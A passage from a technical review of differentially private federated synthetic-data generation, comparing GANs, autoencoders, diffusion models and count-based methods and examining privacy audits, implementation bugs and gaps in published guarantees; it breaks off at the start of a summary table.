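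Quan and colleagues report ε between 0.005 and 0.1 in their logistic regression experiments and describe the noise as moderate, but the formula would require far more noise for those values. The formula probably overstates the noise needed, because it ignores the privacy gained by drawing small random batches, but the theorem still does not justify the reported ε. They also did not clip gradients in their main experiments. A neural network needs clipping or some other limit, because otherwise there is no L from which to calculate the noise.

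### Why the theory does not cover GANs

The convergence theorem assumes that the score is strongly concave in y, the discriminator's parameters. For any fixed generator, the score then has a single peak and at least a minimum curvature everywhere, so training can follow the peak as the generator slowly changes.

A neural discriminator cannot satisfy this assumption. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the discriminator's list of parameters but not its output for any record. Any peak at which the two neurons differ is therefore matched by another peak of equal height elsewhere, whereas a dome has only one.

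In robust logistic regression, the assumption holds because the score includes a penalty that grows with the square of y's distance from equal weights. A designer could add a similar penalty to a discriminator, but it would have to outweigh the network's curvature everywhere. A penalty that strong would leave the discriminator little freedom to learn.

The privacy theorem also requires the score to be strongly convex in x, so that each fixed discriminator has a single best generator. Swapping neurons in the generator rules this out too. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may look restrictive and leave relaxing it to future work.

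Privacy does not require convexity, however. DP-SGD's guarantee relies only on clipping, noise and privacy accounting, so it holds for any neural network. DPMixSGD would also need a change to step 2, which carries earlier gradients forward before adding noise to them, so one record can influence many later messages. If the client built on its earlier noisy estimates instead, the part it carried forward would cause no further privacy loss, because reusing them is post-processing.

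Convergence is the harder part for GANs. Liu and colleagues do not assume strong concavity, but their convergence bound includes an error term that more training does not remove, and privacy noise would increase it. This term shrinks only with the square root of the number of machines, so halving it takes four times as many machines. Clipping also violates their assumption that gradient errors average out to zero.

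### PrivateDiff: the same gap with one data holder

Theory for private min-max training is further ahead when one party holds all the data, and it includes a GAN experiment. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Rates of Differentially Private Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, begin with the obvious method, which clips the gradients of both networks and adds noise to them at every step. With n records and d parameters, they prove that this method can bring the gradient's length down to about

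(√d / (nε))^(1/2),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Their own method, PrivateDiff, improves the exponent from 1/2 to 2/3. They also prove that no private method can do better than an exponent of 1 on every problem of this kind. For 60,000 records, ε = 1 and 1.72 million parameters, the size of Bie and colleagues' discriminator, the three expressions give 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02.

PrivateDiff reduces noise by measuring how much the gradient has changed since the last step. If x has barely moved, the change is small and needs little noise to hide it. The algorithm adds each noisy change to its previous noisy estimate of the gradient. Errors build up, so at regular intervals it starts again from a full gradient with the usual amount of noise.

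This worked well for classifiers trained to maximise AUROC. On a version of MNIST with one class made rare, PrivateDiff scored 0.90 at ε = 0.5, compared with 0.77 for the obvious method and 0.96 without privacy.

For the GAN experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a small Wasserstein GAN on MNIST at three values of ε. They report only how the critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance changed during training. PrivateDiff's estimate was steadier. But an estimate near zero can mean either that the generated digits look real or that the critic has become too poor to tell the difference, which is a common failure in noisy GANs. We cannot tell how good the generator was without a Fréchet inception distance or the accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated images.

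The privacy of this GAN is also in doubt. PrivateDiff computes the generator's gradient using a critic trained without noise, and adds noise to the critic only afterwards. If one record can change the critic substantially, it can change every term in the generator's gradient, and clipping each term separately does not prevent this. Batch normalisation causes the same problem in DP-GAN. The privacy theorem assumes strong concavity, which would limit how much one record can change the critic, but the critic in the experiment was a neural network. The theorem therefore does not establish the stated values of ε.

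PrivateDiff would be hard to use without a server for the same reason. Peers would have to exchange their critics during training, when no noise has been added to them.

### A simpler design that nobody seems to have tested

A group of hospitals could build a peer-to-peer private GAN from existing parts. Each hospital would train its discriminator with DP-SGD, train its generator against that discriminator, and average both networks with its neighbours' copies. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the record-level guarantee would cover everything the hospital sends, even if all its neighbours colluded or someone recorded all traffic between the hospitals. The proof doesn't require convexity or shared secrets.

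No one knows whether the generator would be any good, and the two most relevant experiments suggest conflicting designs. Liu and colleagues updated the generator and discriminator together at every step, which their convergence proof requires. But Bie and colleagues got much better images from a private GAN when they updated the discriminator 50 times for each generator update.

Peers could take 50 noisy discriminator steps between generator updates, but they would have to decide how often to average. Averaging after every step reduces the noise soonest but uses the most traffic. Averaging only after all 50 saves traffic but lets the discriminators drift apart, especially if the hospitals treat different kinds of patient. None of the convergence theorems above covers this schedule with a neural discriminator and privacy noise. A first test could use 16 simulated hospitals on a ring, with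 MNIST divided among them, and compare the generator with one trained on the pooled data at the same ε.

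## How are the privacy guarantees tested, and what do they leave uncovered?

Several of the ε values published for federated GANs are too low because of mistakes in the calculation or the code. A privacy audit can reveal such mistakes. The auditor attacks the trained model many times and works out how large ε must be for the attacks to succeed as often as they did.

### How a privacy audit works

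An audit usually relies on a canary, a record chosen because its presence in the training data should be easy to detect. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) gives a general procedure for auditing.

1. Toss a coin. Train the model with the canary if it lands heads, and without it if it lands tails.
2. Attack the model and record a score for how likely it is that the canary was in the data.
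3. Repeat both steps many times.
4. Choose a threshold for the score and count the attack's correct and incorrect answers.
5. Convert the error rates into a lower bound on ε.

The last step follows from the definition of differential privacy. Let TPR be the share of runs with the canary in which the attack detects it, and FPR the share of runs without the canary in which the attack raises a false alarm. The definition requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so

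ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR].

The auditor calculates a second bound the same way, using the rates at which the attack correctly and incorrectly classifies the canary as absent, and takes the larger of the two bounds.

Suppose an auditor trains 500 GANs with the canary and 500 without it. The attack detects the canary in 200 of the first group (40%) and raises a false alarm in 25 of the second (5%). With a negligible δ, these rates give a lower bound on ε of ln(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1. With only 500 GANs in each group, the true detection rate could be as low as 36% and the false alarm rate as high as 7.3% at 95% confidence, which lowers the bound to about 1.6. A developer's claim that ε is 1 would then almost certainly be false. The audit wouldn't contradict a claim of 3, but a better attack might.

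*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) applies the same formulas to user-level privacy, where the canary must be everything one user contributed. It also corrects for trying five canaries per attack, since an auditor who tries enough canaries will eventually succeed by chance.

The number of runs limits what an audit can prove. Even if the attack never makes a mistake in 400 runs of each kind, the lower bound on ε is only about 4.7. Proving that ε exceeds 10 would require training about 81,000 GANs of each kind. Such an audit therefore could not have shown that GS-WGAN's published ε of 10 was too low, although a simple recount gives about 390.

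Some audits save compute by using a single training run. The auditor tosses a separate coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data, and the attacker guesses which ones were included. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker can expect to get at most 73% of the guesses right, so 90 correct guesses out of 100 would be strong evidence of a larger ε. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that the resulting bound can be looser than one from many runs. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) tries to recover some of the lost precision by analysing the attack's numerical scores instead of reducing each to a yes or no.

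### Six implementations of PATE-GAN

The most thorough audit of a private GAN tested PATE-GAN, in which teacher discriminators vote on artificial records and only noisy votes influence the generator. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) examined six public implementations, including three by some of the method's original authors, and found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs.

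They also tried to reproduce the published results on four datasets at ε = 1 by training classifiers on the artificial records and testing them on real ones. The table shows how much of the published advantage over random guessing each implementation lost on average.

| Implementation | Advantage lost | Main privacy errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors, 2019 | 25% | No teachers or privacy accountant; exact label counts used |
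| Original authors, 2021 | 51% | All teachers see the same part of the data; too little noise |
| synthcity (original authors) | 34% | Every teacher sees all the data; accountant underestimates ε |
| Alan Turing Institute | 77% | No teachers or privacy accountant |
| Borealis AI | 28% | Accountant error; data ranges taken without noise |
| SmartNoise (OpenDP) | 27% | Accountant error |

Some of the errors were small coding mistakes. The 2019 version used Python's exclusive-or operator (`^`) instead of its power operator (`**`). The 2021 version set the noise scale to λ, but the privacy calculation required 1/λ. The tests used a λ of 0.001, so the noise was a millionth of the intended scale.

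Only the 2019 program came close to the published results, and only when given the exact number of training records with each label, which it is designed to take as input. With those counts, it lost 3% of the advantage instead of 25%. The effect was greatest on a set of 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. The classifiers' average AUROC there was 0.876 with the exact counts, close to the 0.874 reported in the original paper, and 0.500 without them, which is no better than guessing.

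The published figures may not have depended on the leak, but nobody has reproduced them with a working version of PATE-GAN. The leak would be easy to repair. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 10 to the count of 492 would protect it at ε = 0.1 and usually change it by only a few per cent.

To audit the programs, Ganev and colleagues trained 24,000 models at a stated ε of 1. The attacker saw only the artificial data. One test used a constructed worst case with four identical records and one very different target record, and the other used the records of 858 patients from a cervical cancer study. In both tests, the measured lower bound on ε was well above 1 for all six implementations.

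The Borealis and SmartNoise results are the most worrying. Both programs divide the data among the teachers correctly, and their accountants overestimate ε, which should stop training early and leave the model more private than promised. The problem may therefore lie partly in PATE-GAN's own privacy analysis, which omits a condition from the theorem it relies on. PATE-GAN also publishes ε without adding noise, even though its value depends on how strongly the teachers agreed, and therefore on the private data. Ganev and colleagues left these discrepancies for future work.

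The developers received reports of the bugs in June 2024. By February 2025, nobody had fixed any of them, although synthcity and SmartNoise each had more than 4,500 downloads a month.

### A proof that covered only one release

A privacy proof may also fail to cover the way a model is trained. *ALIGN-FL* trains a variational autoencoder on each client and sends its decoder, the part that generates data, to a server. One version adds no noise but limits how sharply the decoder's output can change when its input changes, a limit known as a Lipschitz constant, L. An earlier paper by two of the three authors had argued that this limit gives differential privacy. In an appendix, they write that the argument covers only a single release of artificial data, whereas federated training releases data in every round.

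Their corrected theorem puts the total at

ε_total = 2 · T · n · √(2 · L · R_z · R_x),

where T is the number of rounds, n the number of artificial records released, and R_z and R_x the largest possible sizes of the decoder's input and of a real record. The paper omits the proof and gives no value of ε for its experiments. Those used 10 rounds and 5,000 artificial records, and the training penalty pushes L towards 1. For handwritten digits, R_x is at most 28 and R_z is about 4.8, which gives a total of about 1.6 million.

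Even a single round would give about 164,000, so the theorem offers no meaningful privacy at these settings. It also covers only the artificial data, but the clients send the server their whole decoders. The same paper elsewhere lists a formal guarantee for models of this kind as an open problem, and it is safer to treat it as one.

### Errors that keep recurring

Failing to count every use of the data is a common error, and it also explains the low ε in GS-WGAN's centralised experiment. Another common error is protecting the wrong unit, such as single scans instead of whole patients. An audit that plants one scan may not reveal this, so the planted data (the canary) has to match the person or institution that the guarantee is supposed to protect.

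Developers also forget to add noise to simple statistics computed on the real data. Four of the six PATE-GAN implementations rescaled each column using its smallest and largest values, taken directly from the private records. If the oldest patient is 104, the artificial ages may then reach exactly 104, which reveals that someone of that age took part. The hospital could instead use a public range such as 0 to 120, or estimate the range privately, as SmartNoise does. In a federation, the clients have to agree on these ranges before training starts, so the leak can occur before the privacy accountant has recorded anything.

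### Why distance from real records does not establish privacy

Many developers skip differential privacy and check whether the artificial records look too much like real ones. They usually measure the distance to the closest record, which is how far each artificial record is from the most similar training record. They then measure the same distance for a holdout set of real records not used in training. The artificial data pass if the closest artificial records are no nearer to the training data than the closest holdout records.

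Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) report in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that half of the leading synthetic data vendors rely solely on similarity tests to assess privacy. The European Commission used such tests on synthetic data made from cancer patients' records.

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) compared the tests with membership inference attacks on three generators and three tabular datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every artificial dataset passed. The attacks nevertheless identified some people's membership with an AUROC above 0.8. The most vulnerable case was the only person in a US census sample with "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. CTGAN, a GAN for tables, produced that value in 92% of the artificial datasets when this person's record was in the training data, and in none when it wasn't. The tests missed this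 because the artificial records with that value differed from the real person's record in most other columns.

The risk extended beyond unusual people. For one generator, Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 training records and reached an AUROC of at least 0.6 for 200 of them, even though all the artificial datasets had passed privacy testing.

The tests fail because they never compare what happens with and without a person's data. They also rely on averages or the closest 5% of records, so a few exposed people barely affect the result. In an extreme example from Ganev and De Cristofaro's *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023), a developer who publishes an exact copy of the holdout set passes every test, because the two sets of distances are identical, even though half of the private records are now public. Cormode and colleagues make a similar point about k-anonymity.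 It requires every published record to match at least k − 1 others, so publishing each real record k times satisfies it.

Running the privacy tests can leak data. Some vendors let customers check any artificial dataset and see its scores. An attacker can check a dataset, add a target person's record and check it again. If the share of exact matches with the training data changes, that person's record was in the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro also used repeated checks to reconstruct 78–100% of the outliers in the training data. A differentially private generator does not prevent this, because the scores are computed from the real records without added noise.

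Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), who work for the synthetic data vendor Aindo, acknowledge that distance measures often miss membership leaks. In *ReMIA*, they propose a better test, which trains a generator on each of two overlapping datasets. It then trains a classifier to tell the two sets of synthetic records apart, and checks whether the classifier can also tell which real records belonged to which training set. In their experiments, the test was about as sensitive as the strongest attacks, but it takes two training runs instead of hundreds. It can give useful warning of leaks, but a good score shows only that this one attack failed.

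### What a correct guarantee still allows

Differential privacy limits what others learn because a person took part, but not what they learn about a group the person belongs to. If artificial records correctly show that 70% of retired miners in a region have lung disease, an insurer could use this against a retired miner whose data were never collected. Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that artificial data are supposed to preserve such patterns, and that a privacy violation occurs only if including a person's data reveals significantly more about that person. People may still reasonably object to how others use these patterns.

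The privacy guarantee is weaker when several relatives contribute data, because each person's data also reveal information about the others. If five family members contribute genetic data to a model with an ε of 1 per person, their combined ε can reach 5, and an observer's odds about a trait they share could rise by a factor of up to 148 instead of 2.7. Shared records cause the same problem. If three friends each have the same group photograph on their phones, a user-level guarantee hides the contents of any one phone, but the photograph influences training through all three. The friends could remove the duplicates before training only if they knew where every copy was.

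### Poisoning, and the need to inspect updates

Differential privacy also does not ensure that clients are honest. A dishonest client can train on false records (data poisoning) or alter its update directly (model poisoning). *Security and Privacy Issues of Federated Learning* (2023) describes a test in which 15 clients trained an image classifier and the dishonest ones sent reversed or random parameters. The classifier got worse as the number of dishonest clients grew, and eventually failed. In a federated GAN, a dishonest hospital could train its discriminator to accept scans with a false feature, which the shared generator might then learn to produce.

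A user-level guarantee limits the damage one client can do, because no client can change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε, apart from δ. But the limit weakens quickly when clients collude. With ε = 1 and ten dishonest clients, the factor is about 22,000. A record-level guarantee gives even less protection against a dishonest hospital, because the hospital can falsify all its records.

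These limits also hold only if every client clips its update. A server that can read individual updates can enforce this by clipping them again, and can reject suspicious ones. Secure aggregation prevents both because it reveals only the total. If one phone among 1,000 sends an update 1,000 times longer than allowed, it can cancel out all the others, and the server can't trace the strange total to that phone.

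One partial solution is for the server to add up clients' updates in small groups and compare the totals, but each client then has fewer others to hide among. Clients could also attach a cryptographic proof that their hidden update has length at most S, which would stop oversized updates but not harmful ones within that limit.

Local noise makes updates hard to inspect even when they are visible. For a discriminator with 1.72 million parameters and z = 1, an honest client's noise is about 1,300 times as long as its clipped update. A dishonest client can leave out the noise and send a message of the same total length that points entirely in a harmful direction. This message would pass a check on length and push the model as hard as about 1,300 honest clients whose updates all pointed the same way. Peer-to-peer training with local noise is vulnerable to the same attack, and each neighbour has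 only a few other messages to compare with the suspicious one.

### Does a large ε still protect people?

Most of the GANs that produced recognisable images had an ε of 10 or more. Such values may still offer useful protection, because the definition of differential privacy assumes an extremely capable attacker. Ganev and De Cristofaro explain that audits usually come close to the theoretical ε only when the attacker can see inside the model and the training set contains just two or three ordinary records besides a very unusual target. Real attackers rarely have these advantages. Studies have also found that training with differential privacy makes membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction less successful in practice. A GAN with an ε of 10 might therefore resist every attack anyone currently knows how to carry out.

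Attacks improve, and nobody can recall a generator once it is public. Results already vary widely with the choice of attack. Ganev and De Cristofaro tried three published attacks on the same unusual record in a CTGAN trained without privacy noise and got AUROCs of 0.56, 0.65 and 0.80. A developer who knew only the first attack would have concluded that the record was fairly safe.

Ponomareva and colleagues count protection against attacks unknown at the time of release among the main advantages of differential privacy, but this protection weakens as ε grows. At ε = 10, the guarantee rules out very little, so any further protection depends on the weakness of today's attacks. Adding noise with a large ε is still better than adding none, especially if the developer also audits the model, but the evidence of safety is then mostly experimental, and the experiments need repeating as attacks improve.

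Federated training also gives attackers some advantages that the argument for a large ε assumes they lack. A server or neighbour sees the model's parameters, often in every round, and may be able to alter the model that a client trains next. An ε of 10 may be justifiable when the possible attackers are researchers who receive only artificial records, but it is much harder to justify when they are other participants in the training.

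## Do other kinds of generative model solve the problem more easily?

Private GANs are hard to train partly because noise upsets the balance between generator and discriminator. Other generative models avoid this problem, but any large network trained across many clients still needs a lot of noise in total, and without a trusted server every client has to add its own. Some models need less noise because clients release far fewer numbers. This works best for tables, where a set of noisy counts can replace the neural network.

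### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder also has two networks, but they are trained towards a shared goal. The encoder turns a record into a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder rebuilds an approximate record from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt records, and also pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution. Anyone with the decoder can then generate an artificial record by decoding a random draw from that distribution. The images tend to be blurrier than a GAN's, but training doesn't depend on a balance between competing networks, which noise can disturb.

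In *DPD-fVAE* (Pfitzner and Arnrich, 2022), clients keep their encoders local and share only the decoder, because generating data requires only the decoder. This roughly halves the number of shared parameters. The updates then have a smaller norm, which permits a smaller clipping bound S, so the same noise multiplier adds less noise.

They tested two ways of adding the noise. In the central version, the server adds noise to the average of the clients' clipped decoder updates, as in DP-FedAvg-GAN. This gives user-level privacy but requires a trusted server. In the local version, each client trains its decoder with DP-SGD to protect individual records even from the server.

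At ε = 10, classifiers trained on the local version's images reached 91.3% accuracy on MNIST and 80.0% on FashionMNIST. The central version reached 88.1% on MNIST. Of two GANs trained on pooled data, GS-WGAN reached 80% and 65% on the same two datasets, and the better-tuned GAN of Bie and colleagues reached 95.1% and 74.7%. The studies used different classifiers, but the autoencoder seems to be about as useful as a good GAN, even with its data spread over 100 or 500 clients. Its digits were less realistic, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 56.9 compared with 12.8 for the well-tuned GAN.

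The local version's privacy guarantee has a gap, however, because the encoder trains on real records without noise. Removing one record changes the encoder, which changes the codes of all the client's other records and therefore their gradients for the decoder. As with batch normalisation in a DP-GAN, clipping each gradient separately does not limit this combined effect. The central version is unaffected because it clips everything a client sends as a whole.

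### A direct comparison with a GAN

Di Salvo, Nguyen and Ledig (2025), in *Embedding-Based Federated Data Sharing via Differentially Private Conditional VAEs*, close this gap by training the whole autoencoder with DP-SGD. Each hospital keeps its encoder and sends its noisy decoder to a server for averaging, so the hospitals do not have to trust the server. They also trained a GAN under the same record-level bound, ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁴.

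Both models learned from embeddings instead of images. An embedding is a list of numbers that a large pretrained network computes to describe an image. It is much smaller than the image, so the generator can be small too.

The autoencoder and the GAN both gave about 77.6% classification accuracy on 25,211 abdominal CT images split evenly among ten clients. On tissue scans from five hospitals, with only about 500 training images each, the autoencoder did noticeably better. It also had a fifth as many parameters as the GAN, and its embeddings were closer to the real ones.

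These accuracies are weak evidence about the generators alone, because each hospital combined a classifier trained on artificial data with one trained on its own real data. Still, the close result on CT images suggests that a GAN's instability matters less when the data are compact. The drawback of embeddings is that researchers can train classifiers on them but cannot view them as scans.

### PRISM: random masks over a fixed network

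*PRISM* (Seo, Han and Yoo, 2025) replaces the GAN with a single generator whose random weights are never updated. All clients start with the same weights and learn which to keep and which to set to zero. Each round has five steps.

1. The server sends each client a score for every weight. A higher score means a higher probability of keeping that weight.
2. The client adjusts the scores so that generated images match its real images in the mean and covariance of their features. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, computes the features.
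3. The client turns the scores into probabilities, adds Gaussian noise, and limits the results to between 0.1 and 0.9.
4. It uses these probabilities to draw a random mask of zeros and ones, and sends the mask to the server.
5. The server averages the masks and blends the result with the previous probabilities.

Seo and colleagues compared PRISM with two private GANs at a stated ε of 9.8, using ten clients. The table gives the FID (lower is better).

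| Data | Split | GS-WGAN | DP-FedAvg-GAN | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even | 71.1 | 111.1 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Uneven | 338.7 | 153.9 | 34.2 |
| FashionMNIST | Even | 119.3 | 118.5 | 46.2 |
| FashionMNIST | Uneven | 131.6 | 146.6 | 67.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | Even | 230.8 | 221.3 | 49.0 |
| CelebA (faces) | Uneven | 229.0 | 222.8 | 39.8 |

The FID favours PRISM because it compares the mean and covariance of image features, which is almost exactly what PRISM's generator learns to match. The GANs also trained without a pretrained network. Recall, another measure, estimates the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. PRISM's recall was 0.56 on evenly split MNIST but only 0.08 on faces, where both GANs scored zero.

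The privacy guarantee is incomplete too. The noise must be proportional to the sensitivity, but Seo and colleagues don't give the sensitivity's value or clip the probabilities before adding noise. In principle, one record could therefore change every probability from 0 to 1. With 5 million weights, the sensitivity would be about 2,200, and the paper's formula would require noise of about 1,100 on each probability. PRISM could not have learned under that much noise, so the experiments must have used a far smaller sensitivity, but the method does nothing to enforce it.

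### Federated diffusion models

Diffusion models are trained by adding noise to images in many small steps, but this does not make them private by itself, because the training algorithm normally also sees the clean images. Several groups have trained diffusion models with ordinary federated averaging and no privacy noise. Sattarov and colleagues added DP-SGD when training on tabular data.

*Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* (Patel, Zhang and Wang, 2025) divides training between the server and the clients. Each client adds a fixed amount of noise to its images and sends only the noisy copies. The server trains a shared model to generate similar noisy images, and each client trains a private model to remove the noise. As in the method of Reshetova and colleagues, clients add noise to their data once and do not have to trust the server.

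The guarantee for one image is

ε = 2rC² + C · √(8r · ln(1/δ)),

where C is the largest possible length of an image, as a list of pixel values, and r is the strength of the remaining image relative to the noise. For MNIST, Patel and colleagues take C = 10 and apply 400 of the model's 1,000 noise steps, which makes r about 0.24. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is then 95, far too large to be meaningful.

They point out that ε is only 5.2 for a single pixel, and argue that many applications need to protect only certain pixels. But protecting single pixels does not hide a face or a tumour. Their experiment on CIFAR-10 used only 100 noise steps, which gives an ε of 45 per pixel. If all 3,072 values in an image can be as large as assumed for that figure, the formula gives an ε of about 54,000 for the whole image.

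In that experiment, each of two clients had 5,000 images from one group of classes and 50 from the other. For classes that were rare at one client, the FID was 17.3 with the shared model, 23.7 when the client trained alone, and 15.6 with pooled data and no privacy. Patel and colleagues did not compare their method with a GAN.

The guarantee also does not cover the finished images, because they pass through a client's private model, which was trained on real images without privacy protection. A client that publishes these images could reveal records the model memorised. The class labels are not protected either.

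### How counts can generate a table

Tables are easier to model because counts describe many of their patterns. Suppose several hospitals have 1,000 patient records between them, with columns for age group, diagnosis and treatment. They count how often each diagnosis occurs with each age group and with each treatment. They might find that, of 200 patients with pneumonia, 150 are over 60 and 120 received a certain drug.

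A program can generate a record by choosing pneumonia with probability 0.2, then an age over 60 with probability 0.75, and then the drug with probability 0.6, so 9% of the artificial records have that combination. This method assumes that age and treatment are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis. If doctors avoid giving the drug to older pneumonia patients, the artificial records won't show that pattern unless the hospitals also count combinations of all three columns.

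Private counts need relatively little noise. Each patient belongs to exactly one cell in each table of counts, so adding a patient changes one cell by 1, no matter how many cells the table has. With 15 columns, there are 15 tables for single columns and 105 for pairs of columns, or 120 in total. Adding one patient changes 120 counts by 1 each, so the sensitivity is √120, or about 11. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 54. This hardly affects a count of 5,000 but can hide a group of 20 people.

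The hospitals can release these counts once, whereas training a GAN takes thousands of noisy updates. Fitting a generator to the released counts causes no further privacy loss, because this post-processing doesn't use the hospitals' data again. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, count-based methods still dominate private generation of tabular data.

The approach does not carry over to images. Even a 28 × 28 image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, and counts of those pairs would not capture the shape of a digit.

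### HeteroFedSyn: noisy counts from each client

*HeteroFedSyn* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to several clients and a server that follows the protocol but may try to learn private data. Releasing every pair of columns would leave little of the privacy budget for each pair, so the system uses part of the budget to find the pairs that matter most.

1. Each client counts the values in every column and every pair of columns. It compresses the pair counts to a few numbers, adds noise to everything, and sends the results.
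2. The server combines the results and estimates how strongly each pair of columns is related.
3. The server asks for full counts of the most strongly related pairs, and the clients send them with fresh noise.
4. The server adjusts an artificial table until its counts match the noisy ones.

The score in step 2 is the distance between how often two columns' values occur together and how often they would if the columns were unrelated. Noise inflates the measured distance, so the server subtracts the expected excess. An adaptive version also lowers a pair's score when the pairs the server already has largely explain the relationship between those two columns.

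The clients cannot choose the pairs by themselves. If one client has mostly adult men and teenage girls, and another has mostly teenage boys and adult women, each sees a strong link between age and sex that may not exist in the combined data.

The table compares the adaptive version, run with five clients, to PrivSyn, a similar method for pooled data. Query error is the average error when estimating the share of records within a random range of values. The F1 score measures how well classifiers trained on the artificial data perform, on a scale from 0 to 1 (higher is better).

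| Data | Records | ε | Query error, pooled | Query error, five clients | F1, pooled | F1, five clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 32,562 | 0.2 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.652 | 0.609 |
| Adult (census) | 32,562 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.743 | 0.718 |
| Adult (census) | 32,562 | 5 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.752 | 0.728 |
| Shoppers | 12,331 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.726 | 0.707 |
| Obesity | 2,112 | 1 | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.135 | 0.113 |

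These are strong results for the two larger tables. At ε = 1 and without a trusted server, estimated shares in the census data were off by less than one percentage point on average. The obesity table was too small for either method to produce useful training data. Li and colleagues did not test a GAN, but in the comparison by Tao and colleagues, most private GANs reproduced even single columns of pooled tables poorly.

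Counts also avoid much of the trouble that GANs have when data is spread unevenly across clients. Apart from the noise, the clients' counts add up to the counts for the pooled data, whichever client holds each record. In tests on the census data, quality was similar whether clients had similar records, different numbers of records or different kinds of people.

The noise still grows with the number of clients. With five clients, the standard deviation of the total noise is √5, or about 2.2, times that with a trusted server. Quality fell as the number of clients rose from 5 to 25. Secure aggregation could avoid this loss, because the server needs only sums.

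### Counting gene activity under encryption

Local noise works poorly when each hospital has only a few patients. In *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data*, Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala (2026) instead have three servers add the noise to encrypted counts. Their data record how active each gene is in a patient's tumour or blood.

Each hospital splits every value into three random-looking numbers that add up to the value, ignoring multiples of a fixed large number. For example, working modulo 100, it could split 42 into 17, 80 and 45. Each server gets a different pair of these numbers, so one server alone learns nothing about the value, but any two together could recover it. The servers then calculate with the numbers they hold.

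1. For each gene, they sort the hidden values and divide the patients into four equal groups, from lowest to highest activity.
2. They count how many patients with each type of cancer are in each group.
3. They add noise to the hidden counts and reveal only the noisy results to one server.
4. That server fits a generator called Private-PGM to the noisy counts and produces artificial patients.

The servers add the noise only once, so it does not grow with the number of hospitals. On 4,323 samples from ten types of cancer, with 979 features per sample and ε = 10, classifiers trained on the artificial data were 95.4% accurate, compared with 95.8% with pooled data.

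The calculation took about 7 minutes when all servers followed the protocol. Protecting against a server that tampers with the calculation increased this to about 5.8 hours. All three servers ran on one machine, so a real network would add delays. Filienko and colleagues estimate that processing about 20,000 genes would take roughly six days with protection against tampering.

The system counts each gene only against cancer type, not against other genes, so the artificial data can show which genes distinguish two cancers but not how genes vary together within one cancer. The classification test measures exactly the patterns that the system counts.

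The stated ε also doesn't cover everything the servers release. To turn the four groups back into realistic values, the servers reveal the average activity in each group without adding noise. Someone who knew the values of all but one patient in a group could calculate the last one. Filienko and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which they inherited from the centralised method. Adding noise to the averages would fix this but use some of the privacy budget.

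### Voting on a pretrained model's output

If a pretrained model can produce suitable records, the private data are needed only to identify which ones are realistic. Private Evolution, which Ponomareva and colleagues describe for both images and text, does this with votes based on the private records.

1. The pretrained model generates a set of candidates without access to private data.
2. Another pretrained model computes embeddings for the candidates and the private records. Each private record votes for the candidate whose embedding is closest to its own.
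3. The data holder adds noise to the vote counts and keeps the candidates with the most votes.
4. The pretrained model produces variations of these candidates, and the process repeats.

Each record has one vote per round, so the noise does not depend on the size of the model. User-level privacy requires scaling down each person's votes so that the vector of their votes has a length of at most 1.

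With ten rounds, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each vote count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 15. If 100,000 records vote on 1,000 candidates, each candidate gets 100 votes on average, so the popular ones stand out from the noise. With only 500 scans of a rare cancer and 100 candidates, the average is five votes, and the noise hides most differences between candidates.

A federated version would need few changes. The server could send the candidates to the clients, which would compute the embeddings and votes locally and return only the counts. The clients could add their own noise, or each add a small share of the noise and use secure aggregation. In each round, a client would send one number per candidate instead of millions of parameters. But every client would have to run the embedding model itself, because using an outside service would expose its private records.

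For text, private data can also guide each word as the model writes it. The data holder puts private examples into many separate prompts, combines the model's predictions for the next word or word fragment, and adds noise to the choice. Ponomareva and colleagues report that this method can produce thousands of synthetic examples, but the privacy loss grows with the length of the text. The method would also suit federated clients poorly, because they would have to communicate for every word fragment.

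### Is the public data really public?

The privacy guarantees for these methods cover only the private data that clients contribute. If the pretrained model memorised someone's photograph or medical record from the internet, it can reproduce the photograph or record in the artificial data, and ε does not limit this leak. That person may not have agreed to this use, even if the data was public. The autoencoder for embeddings and PRISM also depend on networks trained on outside data, but those networks only describe images and do not generate them.

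The pretraining data may also be too different from the private data. Ponomareva and colleagues expect Private Evolution to do poorly in fields that the pretraining data did not cover, because voting cannot select something the model never produces. This is a serious limitation for data on a rare cancer. Designers also need to know enough about the private data to write good prompts, which is difficult if nobody may look at the data.

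A pretrained network that only encodes images seems more adaptable. Di Salvo and colleagues found that embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, still worked for CT and tissue scans. Pretraining on public images also helped PrivImage reach far higher accuracy than DP-GAN on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 consists of everyday photographs much like those public images.

### Which methods work without a trusted server?

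Most of the alternatives can avoid a trusted server, but several have gaps in their privacy guarantees.

| Method | What leaves the client | Protected unit | Trust required | Quality compared with a GAN at a similar stated ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
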